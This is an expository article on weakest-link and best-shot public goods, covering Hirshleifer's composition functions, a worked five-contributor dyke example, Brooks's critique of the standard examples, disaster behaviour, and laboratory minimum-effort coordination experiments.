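# Weakest-Link and Best-Shot Public Goods: How the Structure of a Good Determines Voluntary Provision

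## Public goods and the rule that combines contributions

The amount of a weakest-link public good equals the smallest contribution anyone makes to it, and the amount of a best-shot public good equals the largest. In neither case do contributions simply add up. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced both ideas in 1983 and asked how much of each good people would supply voluntarily. Economists have since applied his answer to military alliances, counter-terrorism and computer security.

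A public good is one that people cannot be prevented from using, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Olson and Zeckhauser (1967), in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency*, call defence a classic example. An army that deters an invader protects every resident, including those who paid nothing towards it, and population growth does not reduce the protection each resident receives.

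Nobody can exclude non-contributors from a public good, so each contributor has a reason to hold back. A contributor here is anyone who can put effort into the good, whether a person, a firm, a laboratory or a state. CORE Econ's *Public good games and cooperation* gives the example of farmers in south-east Asia who share irrigation works. The works need constant maintenance, and a farmer who skips the repairs still benefits from his neighbours' labour. Free riding means contributing less because others' contributions already supply the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes it from a worse outcome, in which everyone holds back in the hope of benefiting from others' work, and nobody can free ride because the good is never produced.

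To work out how much people will supply, economists start from the best response, which is the contribution that serves a contributor best given what the others do. If a farmer's neighbours are going to clear the whole channel, the farmer's best response may well be to do nothing, but if they are going to leave one stretch blocked, it may be to clear that stretch. A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a set of contributions in which each is a best response to the others. Economists treat it as a prediction because nobody can gain by changing only their own contribution, but it need not be a good outcome for anyone.

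The benchmark is the efficient level, the amount of the good that maximises total benefits minus total costs over all contributors. Underprovision is the gap between the efficient level and the amount that people supply voluntarily. According to *Free Riding and Collective Action*, the textbook view that people will inevitably supply too little of a public good comes from Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave, who stated it in the 1950s.

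### Sum, minimum and maximum

In the textbook view, the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes, so a day's work on an irrigation channel counts the same whoever does it. Hirshleifer argued that this is one of several ways contributions can combine, and that the others are common enough to matter.

He used the term "social composition function" for the rule that turns individual contributions into the amount everyone enjoys, shortened here to "composition function". Sandler (2006), who surveyed its uses in the economics of defence, also calls it the aggregation technology, and found that changing the rule can profoundly change the policy advice. The individual contributions are x₁, x₂ and so on, and X is the amount of the good. The table gives the three rules and applies each to five people who contribute 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4.

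| Good | Composition function | X from 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | X if the lowest contributor adds 1 | X if the highest contributor adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Weakest-link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Best-shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The last two columns matter most for what people will do. Under the sum, an extra unit of effort always adds a unit of the good. Under the minimum, it adds nothing unless it comes from the lowest contributor. Under the maximum, it adds nothing unless it comes from the highest contributor or someone who overtakes them.

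*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to a diagram in the original article, shows how the rules are related by writing each as a weighted sum of the contributions, ranked from smallest to largest. If every weight is one, the result is the ordinary sum. A weight of one on the smallest contribution and zero on the rest gives the minimum, and moving that weight to the largest contribution gives the maximum. Other weights describe goods between the extremes.

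### Dykes, missiles and walls

Hirshleifer illustrates the weakest-link rule with Anarchia, a low-lying, flood-prone island with no government, where each landowner decides how high a dyke to build along his own stretch of coast. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a post on an economics blog, retells the story with four owners. If three build high dykes and the fourth builds a low one, the sea comes in over the low one and floods all four, so the height of the lowest dyke determines everyone's protection. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, collects further cases from the literature in which each participant has something like a veto over the total: a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship, a military front, and a pretty village that one eyesore spoils.

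Brooks, an economist at the University of Tasmania, thinks that Anarchia is a bad example of a weakest-link good. Suppose the island is a square and two people own half each. Each half has a coastline equal to two sides of the square. An owner who distrusts his neighbour can ring his own land by adding a third length of dyke down the middle of the island. This makes each unit of height cost him 50% more, but his protection no longer depends on his neighbour, and the two owners may end up with different levels of a good that was meant to be the same for everyone. It is also wasteful, because the other owner still needs two lengths to complete his own ring, so the pair build five lengths of dyke where four around the coast would do. The objection doesn't change the mathematics of the minimum rule, but it does mean that a good is weakest-link only where nobody can buy separate protection at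 a price worth paying, which has to be checked case by case.

The best-shot rule fits a different sort of defence. Suppose a single missile is heading for a city and several batteries fire at it. The city survives if one interceptor hits. Further hits and near misses add nothing, so the defence is exactly as good as its best shot. Hirshleifer described the general case as a single prize of overwhelming importance to the community, which any one member's effort has a chance of securing. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), an article in the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's Econ Focus, gives a newer example, in which one successful asteroid deflection protects every country on Earth, whichever country pays for it. The article contrasts this with cuts in greenhouse gases, where the contributions of many countries add up.

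All three rules can apply to goods that look alike. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses city walls to illustrate how the reliability of a computer system can depend on the work of many programmers and administrators. If the builders work together on one wall and its strength depends on their combined effort, the defence is a summation good. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can come over at the lowest point, the defence is a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the defence is a best-shot good. Varian adds that many real systems are mixtures.

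So the composition function depends on physical and strategic facts, and a small change in those facts can alter it. The flooding post gives an example in which landowners live along a stream instead of around an island, and each has to clear debris from his own stretch. A blockage floods only the people upstream of it, so one owner's neglect still harms others, but the lowest contribution no longer sets the level of protection for everyone.

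### What Hirshleifer claimed

Hirshleifer claimed that underprovision is considerably milder for a weakest-link good than for an ordinary summation good, and worse for a best-shot good. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) later tested this ordering in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicting the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

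Historians and sociologists had often noticed that people are unusually generous after earthquakes, bombings and other disasters, which is odd if they are free riders by nature. Hirshleifer's explanation was that a disaster can change people's incentives without changing their character. The community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty, which is close to the weakest-link rule, under which someone who shirks also harms himself.

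These claims concern only the gap between what people supply and what would be efficient, and the efficient level itself differs from rule to rule. In Varian's model, the efficient chance that a system works is always lower for a weakest-link system than for one in which efforts add up, because everybody must do more to raise the minimum, while any one person can raise the sum. A weakest-link good can therefore show little underprovision and still be in short supply. Econ Focus points out a complication for the best-shot claim. Since one party can provide the whole good, a rich country with a great deal to lose might simply pay for it. That could make provision more likely, free riding worse, or both, depending on who gains how much and at what cost.

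### The standard example

One numerical example illustrates all the rules. Five identical contributors share a public good and choose their contributions simultaneously, without any agreement among them. Each gains 12X − X²/2 from an amount X of the good and gives up x²/2 to make its own contribution x.

The benefit formula describes a good whose additional units are worth less the more of it people already have. When the amount is X, a little more is worth 12 − X per unit to each contributor: nearly 12 at the start, 2 when X is 10, and nothing when X is 12. The cost formula describes effort that becomes harder the more someone contributes. Contributing 1 costs 0.5, 2 costs 2, and 4 costs 8. For someone already contributing x, a little more costs x per unit.

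Now let the contributions add up. A contributor gains by giving more as long as the extra benefit, 12 − X, exceeds the extra cost, x. It stops where the two are equal:

12 − X = x

Call the total from the other four S, so that X = S + x. Substituting and solving for x gives the best response:

x = (12 − S)/2

The contributor gives 6 units if the others give nothing, 4 if they give a total of 4, and 2 if they give a total of 8. It free rides by giving half a unit less for each unit the others add.

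In equilibrium, 12 − X = x holds for all five contributors. X is the same for everyone, so x must be too, and X = 5x. Substituting gives 12 − 5x = x, so x = 2 and X = 10. This is an equilibrium because when the other four contributors give 2 each, S is 8, and the best response to 8 is 2. Each contributor gains 70 from the good and pays 2 for its share, for a net gain of 68.

For the efficient level, count everyone's benefit. A little more of the good is worth 12 − X per unit to each of five contributors, so it is worth 5(12 − X) to the group. Because effort becomes more costly as it goes on, the cheapest way to produce any given total is to split it equally, and again X = 5x. The group should continue until

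5(12 − X) = x

With X = 5x, this becomes 60 − 25x = x, so x = 60/26, or about 2.31, and X is about 11.5. Each contributor's net gain would then be about 69.2. Voluntary provision is about 1.5 units, or 13 per cent, below the efficient level.

Each contributor stops too early because it ignores the benefit to the other four. At X = 10, a little more of the good costs the contributor 2 per unit and brings it a benefit of 2 per unit, so it has no reason to continue. The same addition would also bring each of the others a benefit of 2 per unit, or 8 in all.

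A simple promise to give more would not hold, because each of the five contributors would gain by breaking it. If all five agreed to give 2.31, any one of them could expect about 9.2 from the other four, and the best response to 9.2 is to give about 1.4. Cutting back to that amount would raise the defector's net gain by about 0.85 and lower each of the others' by about the same, so the other four together would lose about four times what the defector gained.

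The equal sharing in this solution comes from the assumption that each additional unit of effort costs an agent more than the last. Varian instead assumes that an agent's cost per unit is constant. In his summation case, each agent has a level of total effort at which it would stop contributing, and this level is highest for the agent with the largest benefit relative to its cost. That agent works until total effort reaches its level, and the others free ride because they don't want to add more. This agent may not have the lowest cost, since another could have a lower cost but benefit less from the result.

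The effect of group size depends on such assumptions too. Varian attributes to Hirshleifer the result that underprovision of a summation good rises with the number of contributors. This holds in Varian's own model, where identical agents supply the same total regardless of their number while the efficient total rises. In the standard example, however, underprovision first rises and then falls. A lone contributor gives 6 units, which is efficient because no one else benefits. Two contributors supply 8 units when 9.6 would be efficient, five supply 10 against 11.5, and ten supply about 10.9 against 11.9. The shortfall narrows because no one in the example benefits from more than 12 units.

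## Weakest-link goods: why contributors match each other

Suppose the five contributors of the standard example move to Anarchia, where the amount of protection is the height of the lowest dyke. As before, each gains 12X − X²/2 from an amount X of the good and bears a cost of x²/2 for contributing x. They free rode on one another when their contributions were added together, but they have no reason to when only the lowest contribution counts. The new difficulty is that they can settle at any common level from zero to the efficient one.

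### The best response

Write m for the smallest contribution among the other four. A contributor that gives more than m pays for the excess and gets nothing in return, since X stays at m. If it gives less than m, its own contribution is the lowest and X = x. Its net gain is then

12x − x²/2 − x²/2 = 12x − x²

A little more of the good is worth 12 − x per unit to this contributor and costs it x per unit, so it does best to continue until x is 6, provided nobody else stops sooner. The best response is therefore

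x = min(m, 6)

The contributor matches the lowest contribution among the others, up to a ceiling of 6, the most it would give however much the others gave. Varian derives the same rule for two people who look after a computer system. Each matches the other's effort up to his own ceiling, which is higher the more he benefits relative to his cost of effort.

When contributions are summed, a contributor gives half a unit less for each unit the others add. Under the weakest-link rule, it gives a full unit more for each unit by which the others raise their minimum, until it reaches its ceiling. In the summation equilibrium, the other four contribute 8 units in total, and the fifth would still have a net gain of 64 if it gave nothing, only 4 less than it gets by doing its share. On Anarchia, if the others each gave 6, a contributor would get 36 by matching them but would get nothing if it didn't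 contribute. It cannot free-ride, because the level of the good would fall to match its own lower contribution.

### A range of equilibria

Unequal contributions cannot be an equilibrium, because anyone above the minimum is wasting effort. A common level above 6 cannot be one either, because each contributor would rather drop back to 6. Every common level from 0 to 6 is an equilibrium. For example, if five owners each have a dyke of height 3, none of them gains by changing his own. Raising it to 4 costs him 3.5 more and makes him no safer, while lowering it to 2 saves him 2.5 but loses him protection worth 9.5.

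| Common level | Benefit to each | Cost to each | Net gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 31.5 | 4.5 | 27 |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| 7 | 59.5 | 24.5 | 35 |

The highest equilibrium, 6, is also the efficient level. To raise the minimum by one unit, all five contributors have to add a unit each. The group's total net gain at a common level X is therefore

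5(12X − X²/2) − 5X²/2 = 5(12X − X²)

The group's total net gain is five times each contributor's own, so both are largest at the same point. When the good depended on the sum of contributions, a contributor that added a unit paid the whole cost and received a fifth of the benefit, so it stopped contributing too early. With a weakest-link good, each contributor pays a fifth of the cost of raising the minimum and receives a fifth of the benefit.

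At any level below 6, the group suffers a coordination failure, in which it settles in one equilibrium when another would leave everybody better off. If all five are at 2, each has a net gain of 20 and could have 36, but none of them can bring this about alone. Even identical contributors may therefore underprovide a weakest-link good completely, partly or not at all, and Hirshleifer's claim that underprovision is mild depends on the group settling near 6.

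The range of equilibria occurs in the extreme case, where only the lowest contribution counts. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, considers goods for which every contribution counts but low ones count more, and finds a single equilibrium.

### The case for the highest equilibrium

The simplest reason to expect contributors to give 6 is that they all prefer it to any lower equilibrium. Unlike in the summation case, no one has to sacrifice anything for the others. They would also keep a promise to give 6, because no one gains by breaking it if the others keep it.

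Jack Hirshleifer and David Hirshleifer make this case with a two-person game in their textbook *Price Theory and Applications* (1998), which Brooks quotes. Each player either contributes, at a cost of 1, or does not. If both contribute, each receives a benefit of 2. Otherwise neither receives anything, so a lone contributor loses 1. The game has three equilibria, in which both players contribute, neither does, or each contributes with a probability of one half. The players follow the same strategy in all three, and the Hirshleifers think it plausible that players who are going to match each other anyway will both contribute, since that leaves both better off.

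That argument is persuasive for two people who understand the game and trust each other to understand it, but weaker if they have doubts. A player who thinks the other will contribute with probability p expects 2p − 1 from contributing, so contributing is worthwhile only if p is above one half. If five people face the same stakes and the good requires all of them, each needs the chance that the other four all contribute to be above one half. If their decisions are independent and equally likely, each of the four must have a chance of contributing above about 84 per cent. The standard example carries the same risk. A dyke of height 6 costs 18, and its owner loses the whole 18 if a single neighbour builds nothing, while an owner who builds nothing can never lose. The highest equilibrium is the best one for everybody, but it also exposes each owner to the largest loss from misjudging the others.

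A stronger argument applies when contributors move in turn and each can see what the earlier ones did. In Varian's two-agent version, the second agent matches the first, up to his own ceiling. The first knows this, so he has no reason to give less or more than the lower of their two ceilings. The only outcome is the highest of the equilibria possible when both move at the same time. Hirshleifer had made the same point in 1983 and used it to justify treating the highest equilibrium as the reasonable prediction.

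The reasoning extends to the five contributors if one works backwards. The last to build sees the lowest of the four existing dykes and matches it, up to 6. The fourth knows the fifth will do this, so he too matches the lowest dyke he sees, up to 6. The third and second reason in the same way, and the first, who has nobody to match, builds to 6. This works because each owner can see the earlier dykes and nobody can take his down later. If people must commit before they know what the others have done, the argument shows only that they would have reached 6 with better information. Experiments are needed to find out whether real groups reach it anyway.

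### The least willing contributor

So far the five contributors have been identical. Suppose instead that the fifth one's cost triples, from x²/2 to 3x²/2, because its stretch of coast is rocky or its labour is dear. A little more height now costs it 3x per unit, and it stops where

12 − x = 3x

which gives a ceiling of 3. The other four would still go up to 6, but nothing they build above 3 protects anyone. The equilibria are now the common levels from 0 to 3.

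The efficient level falls as well, though by less. The group's marginal benefit from height is still 5(12 − X), and the marginal cost is now 4X for the four ordinary contributors combined plus 3X for the fifth. Setting 5(12 − X) = 7X gives X = 5. Even the highest equilibrium is now 2 units, or 40 per cent, below the efficient level.

If everyone went from 3 to 5, each of the four ordinary contributors would gain 8, and the fifth would lose 8. The group would gain 24 overall, but the fifth has no reason to agree unless the others compensate it. This is one argument for transfers to the weakest contributor.

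In Varian's model, too, the agent with the lowest benefit relative to its cost determines the system's reliability. That agent may have ordinary costs but little to lose if the system fails. If the fifth contributor had the original costs but gained nothing from the dyke, its ceiling would be 0 and nobody would build anything, although the efficient level would be about 5.3.

Inequality therefore weakens Hirshleifer's best-known claim, that voluntary provision comes closer to the efficient level for weakest-link goods than for summation goods. Tripling the fifth contributor's cost in the summation version of the example leaves voluntary provision at 9.75 units against an efficient 11.5, a gap of 15 per cent. The other four make up for some of what the fifth no longer gives, and it matters little who contributes. For the weakest-link good the gap is 40 per cent even if the group reaches its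 highest equilibrium. The lost net benefits are about 2 per cent for the summation good and 16 per cent for the weakest-link good. The larger loss arises because the fifth contributor ignores the losses its low dyke imposes on the others, not because it free rides on them. Hirshleifer's ordering is safe when contributors are fairly alike and reach a high equilibrium, but it can reverse otherwise.

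Unequal ceilings also help explain the error that Hirshleifer corrected in 1985. His original article included a diagram of two people's contributions, with A's measured along the bottom and B's up the side. It showed each person's indifference curves, which join combinations of contributions that the person finds equally good. Hirshleifer had drawn these curves with a bend. But where A gives less than B, A's contribution alone determines how much of the good there is, so A gains nothing if B gives more. A's curves must therefore be straight vertical lines in that region, and B's must be horizontal where B gives less. One of A's vertical lines is the best for A, and it marks the most that A would ever give.

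In the corrected diagram, each person's best responses follow the matching rule derived above, running along the diagonal up to that person's ceiling. The two sets of best responses overlap from zero to the lower ceiling. Hirshleifer still placed the equilibrium at the top of this overlap, as in the original article, so the error did not change the prediction. He pointed out that between the two ceilings, one person can gain only at the other's expense, and that the efficient point lies in this range if marginal cost rises with contributions. The standard example with a costly fifth contributor has the same layout, with ceilings of 3 and 6 and an efficient level of 5. Hirshleifer added that the old diagram would have been more accurate for goods between the minimum and the sum.

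All this assumes that contributors know one another's costs. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analyse a weakest-link good whose contributors each know only their own costs. Even when the contributors are alike before they learn their costs, the game has several equilibria, and the best of them is inefficient. A contributor with low costs risks wasting part of a large contribution, because someone else may have high costs and give less.

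### What happens in larger groups

If contributors are identical, their number doesn't change the efficient level of a weakest-link good or its highest equilibrium. Both stay at 6 in the example, and the five in the efficiency calculation cancels out, as any other number would. Varian gets the same result for system reliability.

Group size can affect reliability when agents' costs differ. Varian considers agents who value the system equally but whose costs are drawn from the same distribution. When efforts add up, reliability depends on the agent with the lowest cost. Larger groups therefore tend to produce more reliable systems, because they are likely to contain someone with a lower cost. Under the minimum rule, reliability depends on the agent with the highest cost, so larger groups tend to produce less reliable systems because they are likely to contain someone with a higher cost.

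Even a small share of high-cost people can greatly reduce provision. Suppose one person in ten has the tripled cost of the fifth contributor, and everyone else has the ordinary cost. A randomly chosen group of five has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one high-cost person, and a group of twenty has an 88 per cent chance. One such person lowers the highest equilibrium from 6 to 3. The efficient level changes little because it depends on the average cost, and it is still about 5.5 in a group of twenty with two high-cost members. Larger groups are therefore more likely to fall well short of the efficient level, even if everyone coordinates perfectly.

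### Unselfish conduct in disasters

If Hirshleifer is right, much of what looks like altruism in disasters is self-interest under the weakest-link rule. His evidence was historical. He had been studying disasters since the early 1960s, and his 1983 article cites research on the social effects of bombing and a book about the New York blackout of 1965. *Economic Behaviour in Adversity* (1988), a collection of his essays, reprints the article along with "Disaster Behaviour: Altruism or Alliance?" and studies of the Black Death and war damage insurance. In an article for the economics website Econlib, he described disasters as natural economic experiments, comparable to engineers' tests that load a material until it breaks. He distinguished calamities that strike one community, such as a tornado, a flood or a bombing raid, from catastrophes that strike a whole society.

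Researchers in other fields broadly agree about the behaviour he wanted to explain. In *Images of Disaster Behavior* (1971), Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes, sociologists at Ohio State University's Disaster Research Center, treated common beliefs about how people act in disasters as myths. Kathleen Tierney, a sociologist at the University of Colorado, told Live Science for its article *Post-Disaster Looting* that looters are a small fraction of the people affected and most people act altruistically.

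Why people behave well after a flood is harder to establish, because their behaviour fits at least two explanations. Hirshleifer's requires only a change in incentives. Jamil Zaki, a psychologist at Stanford University, instead proposes "catastrophe compassion". As Think Global Health describes it, a shared bad experience strengthens people's empathy and solidarity, which makes them more cooperative.

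When a neighbour does less, a person who follows the matching rule also does less, because effort above the minimum is wasted, but a compassionate person might well do more. Compassion could also lead a donor on another continent to pay for the lowest dyke in a flooded town. The weakest-link rule gives him no reason to do so, because he does not depend on that dyke.

*In a Catastrophe, Compassion Rises*, an article by the disaster-relief organisation Team Rubicon, reports a study of ten years of data from American counties that partly supports each side. Crime fell after natural disasters, but so did charitable donations from inside the disaster zone. The fall in donations counts against the idea that disaster makes people more generous in general. It also gives little support to Hirshleifer, since victims may give less money simply because they have less, and the duties he had in mind were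 not cash gifts.

Blame also seems to matter. According to PreventionWeb's *Community cooperation following disasters key to recovery, Stanford study finds*, research led by Hayagreeva Rao found that a community's resilience depends partly on whether people attribute the disaster to others in the community. Even if an earthquake and an epidemic put the same demands on everyone, people might cooperate less in the epidemic because they hold their neighbours responsible for it. This could be consistent with matching, because people who blame their neighbours may also expect them to contribute less, and under the minimum rule low expectations are enough to produce a low equilibrium.

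The explanation also depends on disasters resembling the minimum rule, and many do so only in part. A town piling sandbags along a river comes close, because one gap lets the water in. Digging survivors out of rubble is closer to the sum, because every extra person helps and one idle neighbour does not undo the work of the rest, yet people still dig. The weakest-link rule probably explains some of the good conduct that Hirshleifer had in mind, in emergencies where one person's failure endangers everyone, while compassion or something like it explains the rest.

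### Which goods really are weakest-link

The model assumes that a contributor who is unhappy with the minimum has no alternative. Brooks objects that an islander can build a dyke around his own land. The numbers in the standard example show how much the model's result depends on this assumption.

Suppose two identical owners share the square island, and a dyke of height x along an owner's own two lengths of coast costs x²/2. Adding a third length down the middle, so that the dyke rings his land, raises the cost to 3x²/4. The best height for a ring is 4.8, which gives him a net gain of 28.8. That is less than the 36 he would get if both owners built to 6 along the coast, but more than he gets by matching a neighbour whose dyke is lower than about 3.3. The option of building a ring therefore rules out the worst coordination failures, those with a common level below about 3.3, even though neither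 owner ends up building one. The equilibria shrink from the range 0 to 6 to the range 3.3 to 6.

If the second owner's cost triples, so that he stops at 3, the first owner does build the ring. Matching the second owner would give him a net gain of 27, while ringing his own land at a height of 4.8 gives him 28.8. The two owners then have dykes of different heights, and the least willing contributor no longer sets the level for both. A shared dyke of height 4 would give them a combined net gain of 48, compared with 46.8 with the ring, but the second owner would want compensation for agreeing to it.

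Building one dyke together solves the coordination problem and avoids the need for an inner wall. But Brooks shows that when one owner places little value on protection, the pair can be better off if the other rings only his own land. With the numbers above and a neighbour who wants no dyke at all, the ring yields 28.8 and the best common dyke yields 24.

The objection weakens as separate protection becomes more expensive. If four owners each hold a quarter of the island, each has as much inner boundary as coast, so a ring doubles the cost instead of adding half. The weakest-link model fits better as the plots get smaller.

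Brooks tests the other examples in the literature and thinks nearly all of them fail to fit the weakest-link rule. Wartime convoys sailed at the speed of their slow ships, but when a ship had engine trouble the convoy went on without it, and the *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic alone because she was fast enough to outrun submarines. As on the island, the group can drop its weakest member, or a strong member can protect itself. Some military fronts fit the rule, such as the Maginot Line, the chain of French forts that the German army bypassed through Belgium in 1940. In the First World War, however, an enemy often overran part of a front without the whole front collapsing.

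Orchestras and village views aren't strict weakest-link goods either, but for a different reason. Nobody can buy a private version of the performance, but one bad player doesn't reduce it to his own level. Listeners can still enjoy the rhythm section when the guitarist is poor, and a visitor can regret one ugly building and admire the rest. Low contributions strongly affect the quality of these goods but don't fully determine it, so the goods fall somewhere between those that depend on the minimum contribution and those that depend on the sum.

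Brooks also quotes, but does not test, the example of a line of people passing bricks from hand to hand. It meets the condition on level, because bricks arrive at the far end no faster than the slowest person can pass them. Whether it meets the condition on escape depends on the distance. If the line is short, the others can close up around someone who has stopped, or carry the bricks themselves.

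The best candidate for a weakest-link good is a bridge hung from a chain, with each member of the community responsible for one link. Nineteenth-century engineers hung large bridges from iron chains, including the one that joins Buda and Pest. When a single link of the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River broke in 1967, the whole bridge fell and 46 people died. An individual could have avoided the risk from that link only by using another bridge. Brooks accepts the logic but rejects the example because he wrongly believes that builders used only ropes and cables, in which other strands can take the load when one fails.

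## Whether groups reach a high minimum: the experiments

All five owners on Anarchia prefer a common height of 6 to any lower one, but they may not build that high. Each owner has to choose a height before he knows what his neighbours will do. If he builds to 6 and a neighbour stops at 2, he gains a net 4, but he would have gained a net 20 by building to 2.

### How sure a contributor has to be

The Hirshleifers' yes-or-no game gives a simple measure of this risk. Contributing costs half of what it can bring in, so it pays only if the chance that all the others contribute is above one half. In a group of n people, if each of the others contributes with probability p and they decide independently, the condition is

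pⁿ⁻¹ > 1/2

| Group size | How sure one must be of each other member | Chance that all the others contribute if each is 90% likely to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 84% | 66% |
| 10 | 93% | 39% |
| 15 | 95% | 23% |
| 24 | 97% | 9% |

If each of the other members is 90 per cent likely to contribute, contributing is therefore worthwhile in a group of five but not in a group of ten. Even if contributing cost a quarter of the benefit instead of half, a member of a group of ten would have to be 86 per cent sure that each of the other nine would contribute.

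The figures in the table apply to members who choose independently. People with the same habits or information tend to contribute together or hold back together, so a group of them can reach a high minimum with less confidence in each member than the table implies.

### Fifteen students in Texas

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) put groups of students in this position. Crawford (1991) describes the design and tries to explain the results in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. In each round, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times his own effort. The table shows the payoffs in dollars.

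| Lowest effort in the group | Player's own effort is 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | – | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 6 | – | – | – | – | – | 1.20 | 1.10 |
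| 7 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1.30 |

Choosing 1 earns 0.70 whatever the others do. Choosing 7 earns 1.30 if everyone else also chooses 7, but only 0.10 if even one person chooses 1. Compared with choosing 1, a person who chooses 7 can gain or lose 60 cents, so, as in the yes-or-no game, he needs a better than even chance that everyone else will choose 7 too.

The groups had 14 to 16 members, all undergraduates at Texas A&M University, and stayed together for ten rounds. After each round the players learned the group's lowest effort. Their first choices varied widely, but effort then fell quickly. By the tenth round 72 per cent of the players were choosing an effort of 1, and 1 was the most common final choice in every group. When everyone in a group chooses 1, each player earns 0.70 per round, a little over half the maximum possible.

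Confusion about the rules can't explain this. In a second phase, the experimenters made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. Immediately, 84 per cent of the players chose 7, and by the fifth round 96 per cent did. When the experimenters restored the cost, effort fell faster than before, and within five rounds 84 per cent of players chose 1.

The figures from the free phase also show how demanding the minimum rule is. If each player in a group of fifteen has an 84 per cent chance of choosing 7, the chance that a given player's fourteen partners all choose 7 is only 9 per cent. If each player's chance is 96 per cent, that figure rises to 56 per cent, which is barely enough to justify choosing 7 once effort costs money again.

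Some of the same students later played in pairs, with the original payoffs. When they kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their efforts drifted with no clear trend, so small size alone was not enough to produce high effort. Someone with a fixed partner can choose 7 at a loss for a round or two, hoping the partner will follow. Crawford thinks only the players in fixed pairs were trying to influence each other this way. A member of a group of fifteen has much less hope of succeeding, because he cannot raise the minimum unless he alone is choosing the lowest effort. In some sessions the experimenters announced everyone's effort instead of just the lowest, but this seems to have made little difference.

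Crawford uses a simpler game to explain why effort falls in large groups. Players choose an effort of 1 or 2. An effort of 1 always pays 1, while an effort of 2 pays 2 if everyone involved has chosen 2, and nothing otherwise. When members of a large population play in random pairs, those who choose 2 earn more on average as long as fewer than half the population chooses 1, so players choosing 1 have a reason to switch. When the whole population plays together, a single player who chooses 1 still earns 1 but reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0. If players copy whatever pays best, the others will then switch to 1 as well.

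A related experiment by the same three economists supports this explanation. They paid groups of nine according to the median effort, which one low choice hardly affects. With few exceptions, each group settled within ten rounds at its first-round median, and effort did not generally fall to the lowest level.

### Groups that did not collapse

Not every experiment finds this collapse. Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game*, ran the standard experiment in Copenhagen and found that groups of six often reached the highest equilibrium. Groups with more Danes had higher minimums. Engelmann and Normann concluded that earlier groups had failed partly because of who the players were.

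A larger experiment in the same city had a much worse result. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, report that only 7 of 78 groups of four reached the highest equilibrium. Danes again tended to start higher, but groups with more Danes did not end up better coordinated, so being Danish seems to offer little protection against coordination failure. The payoffs were deliberately harsher, since a unit of effort cost two-thirds of what it could bring in. By the arithmetic above, a player had to be about 87 per cent sure of each of the other three. But a member of a group of six with the standard payoffs has to be just as sure of each of the others, so the harsher payoffs only cancelled out the advantage of the smaller groups.

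The groups of four mostly failed to reach a high minimum because their members' first-round efforts were too far apart. The average effort in that round was about 5, but the lowest effort in a group averaged between 2.5 and 2.8. Players above the minimum then tended to come down to it, cutting their effort in the next round between 51 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the game.

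Gärtner and colleagues tested whether playing more rounds would help. In an experiment by Berninghaus and Ehrhart (1998), with groups of eight, one group in six reached the highest equilibrium when the game lasted 10 rounds, and five in six did when it lasted 90. But Berninghaus and Ehrhart held total earnings constant, so each round of the longer game was also worth less. Gärtner and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the value of each round separately and found that neither mattered. Over 10 rounds, 3 of 38 groups succeeded, and over 50 rounds, 4 of 40 did.

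The results may conflict because, in the earlier experiment, the computer repeated a player's previous choice if he ran out of time. This may have kept some high contributors' effort up long enough for others to catch up. In the 90-round game, players at the minimum raised their effort 62 per cent of the time, but in the 50-round games of Gärtner and colleagues they did so less than 20 per cent of the time. The sample was also small, with six groups per version.

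Some groups of intermediate size reach a high minimum, while others fall to a low one. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, had eight groups of eight play the Texas game for 30 rounds in Maastricht. Three groups coordinated on an effort of 7 in the middle of the game, one kept its minimum at 3 towards the end, and the other four soon approached 1. None of their groups of 24 coordinated efficiently.

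### Raising the minimum

A temporary bonus can help a small group recover from poor coordination. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) had groups of four play first with low benefits from coordination, and most settled at a poor outcome. Coordination improved when the experimenters raised the benefits, and a large increase worked no better than a small one. Most of the improvement remained after they cut the benefits again.

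A larger bonus did not work better, which suggests that players were not simply weighing the benefit of effort against the risk. More likely, the change gave all four players a reason to try again at the same moment, and once they had seen each other succeed, they no longer needed the bonus. A fresh start without better payoffs does not seem to be enough. In the experiment by Gärtner and colleagues, effort also jumped whenever a new block of rounds began, but it fell back after a few rounds.

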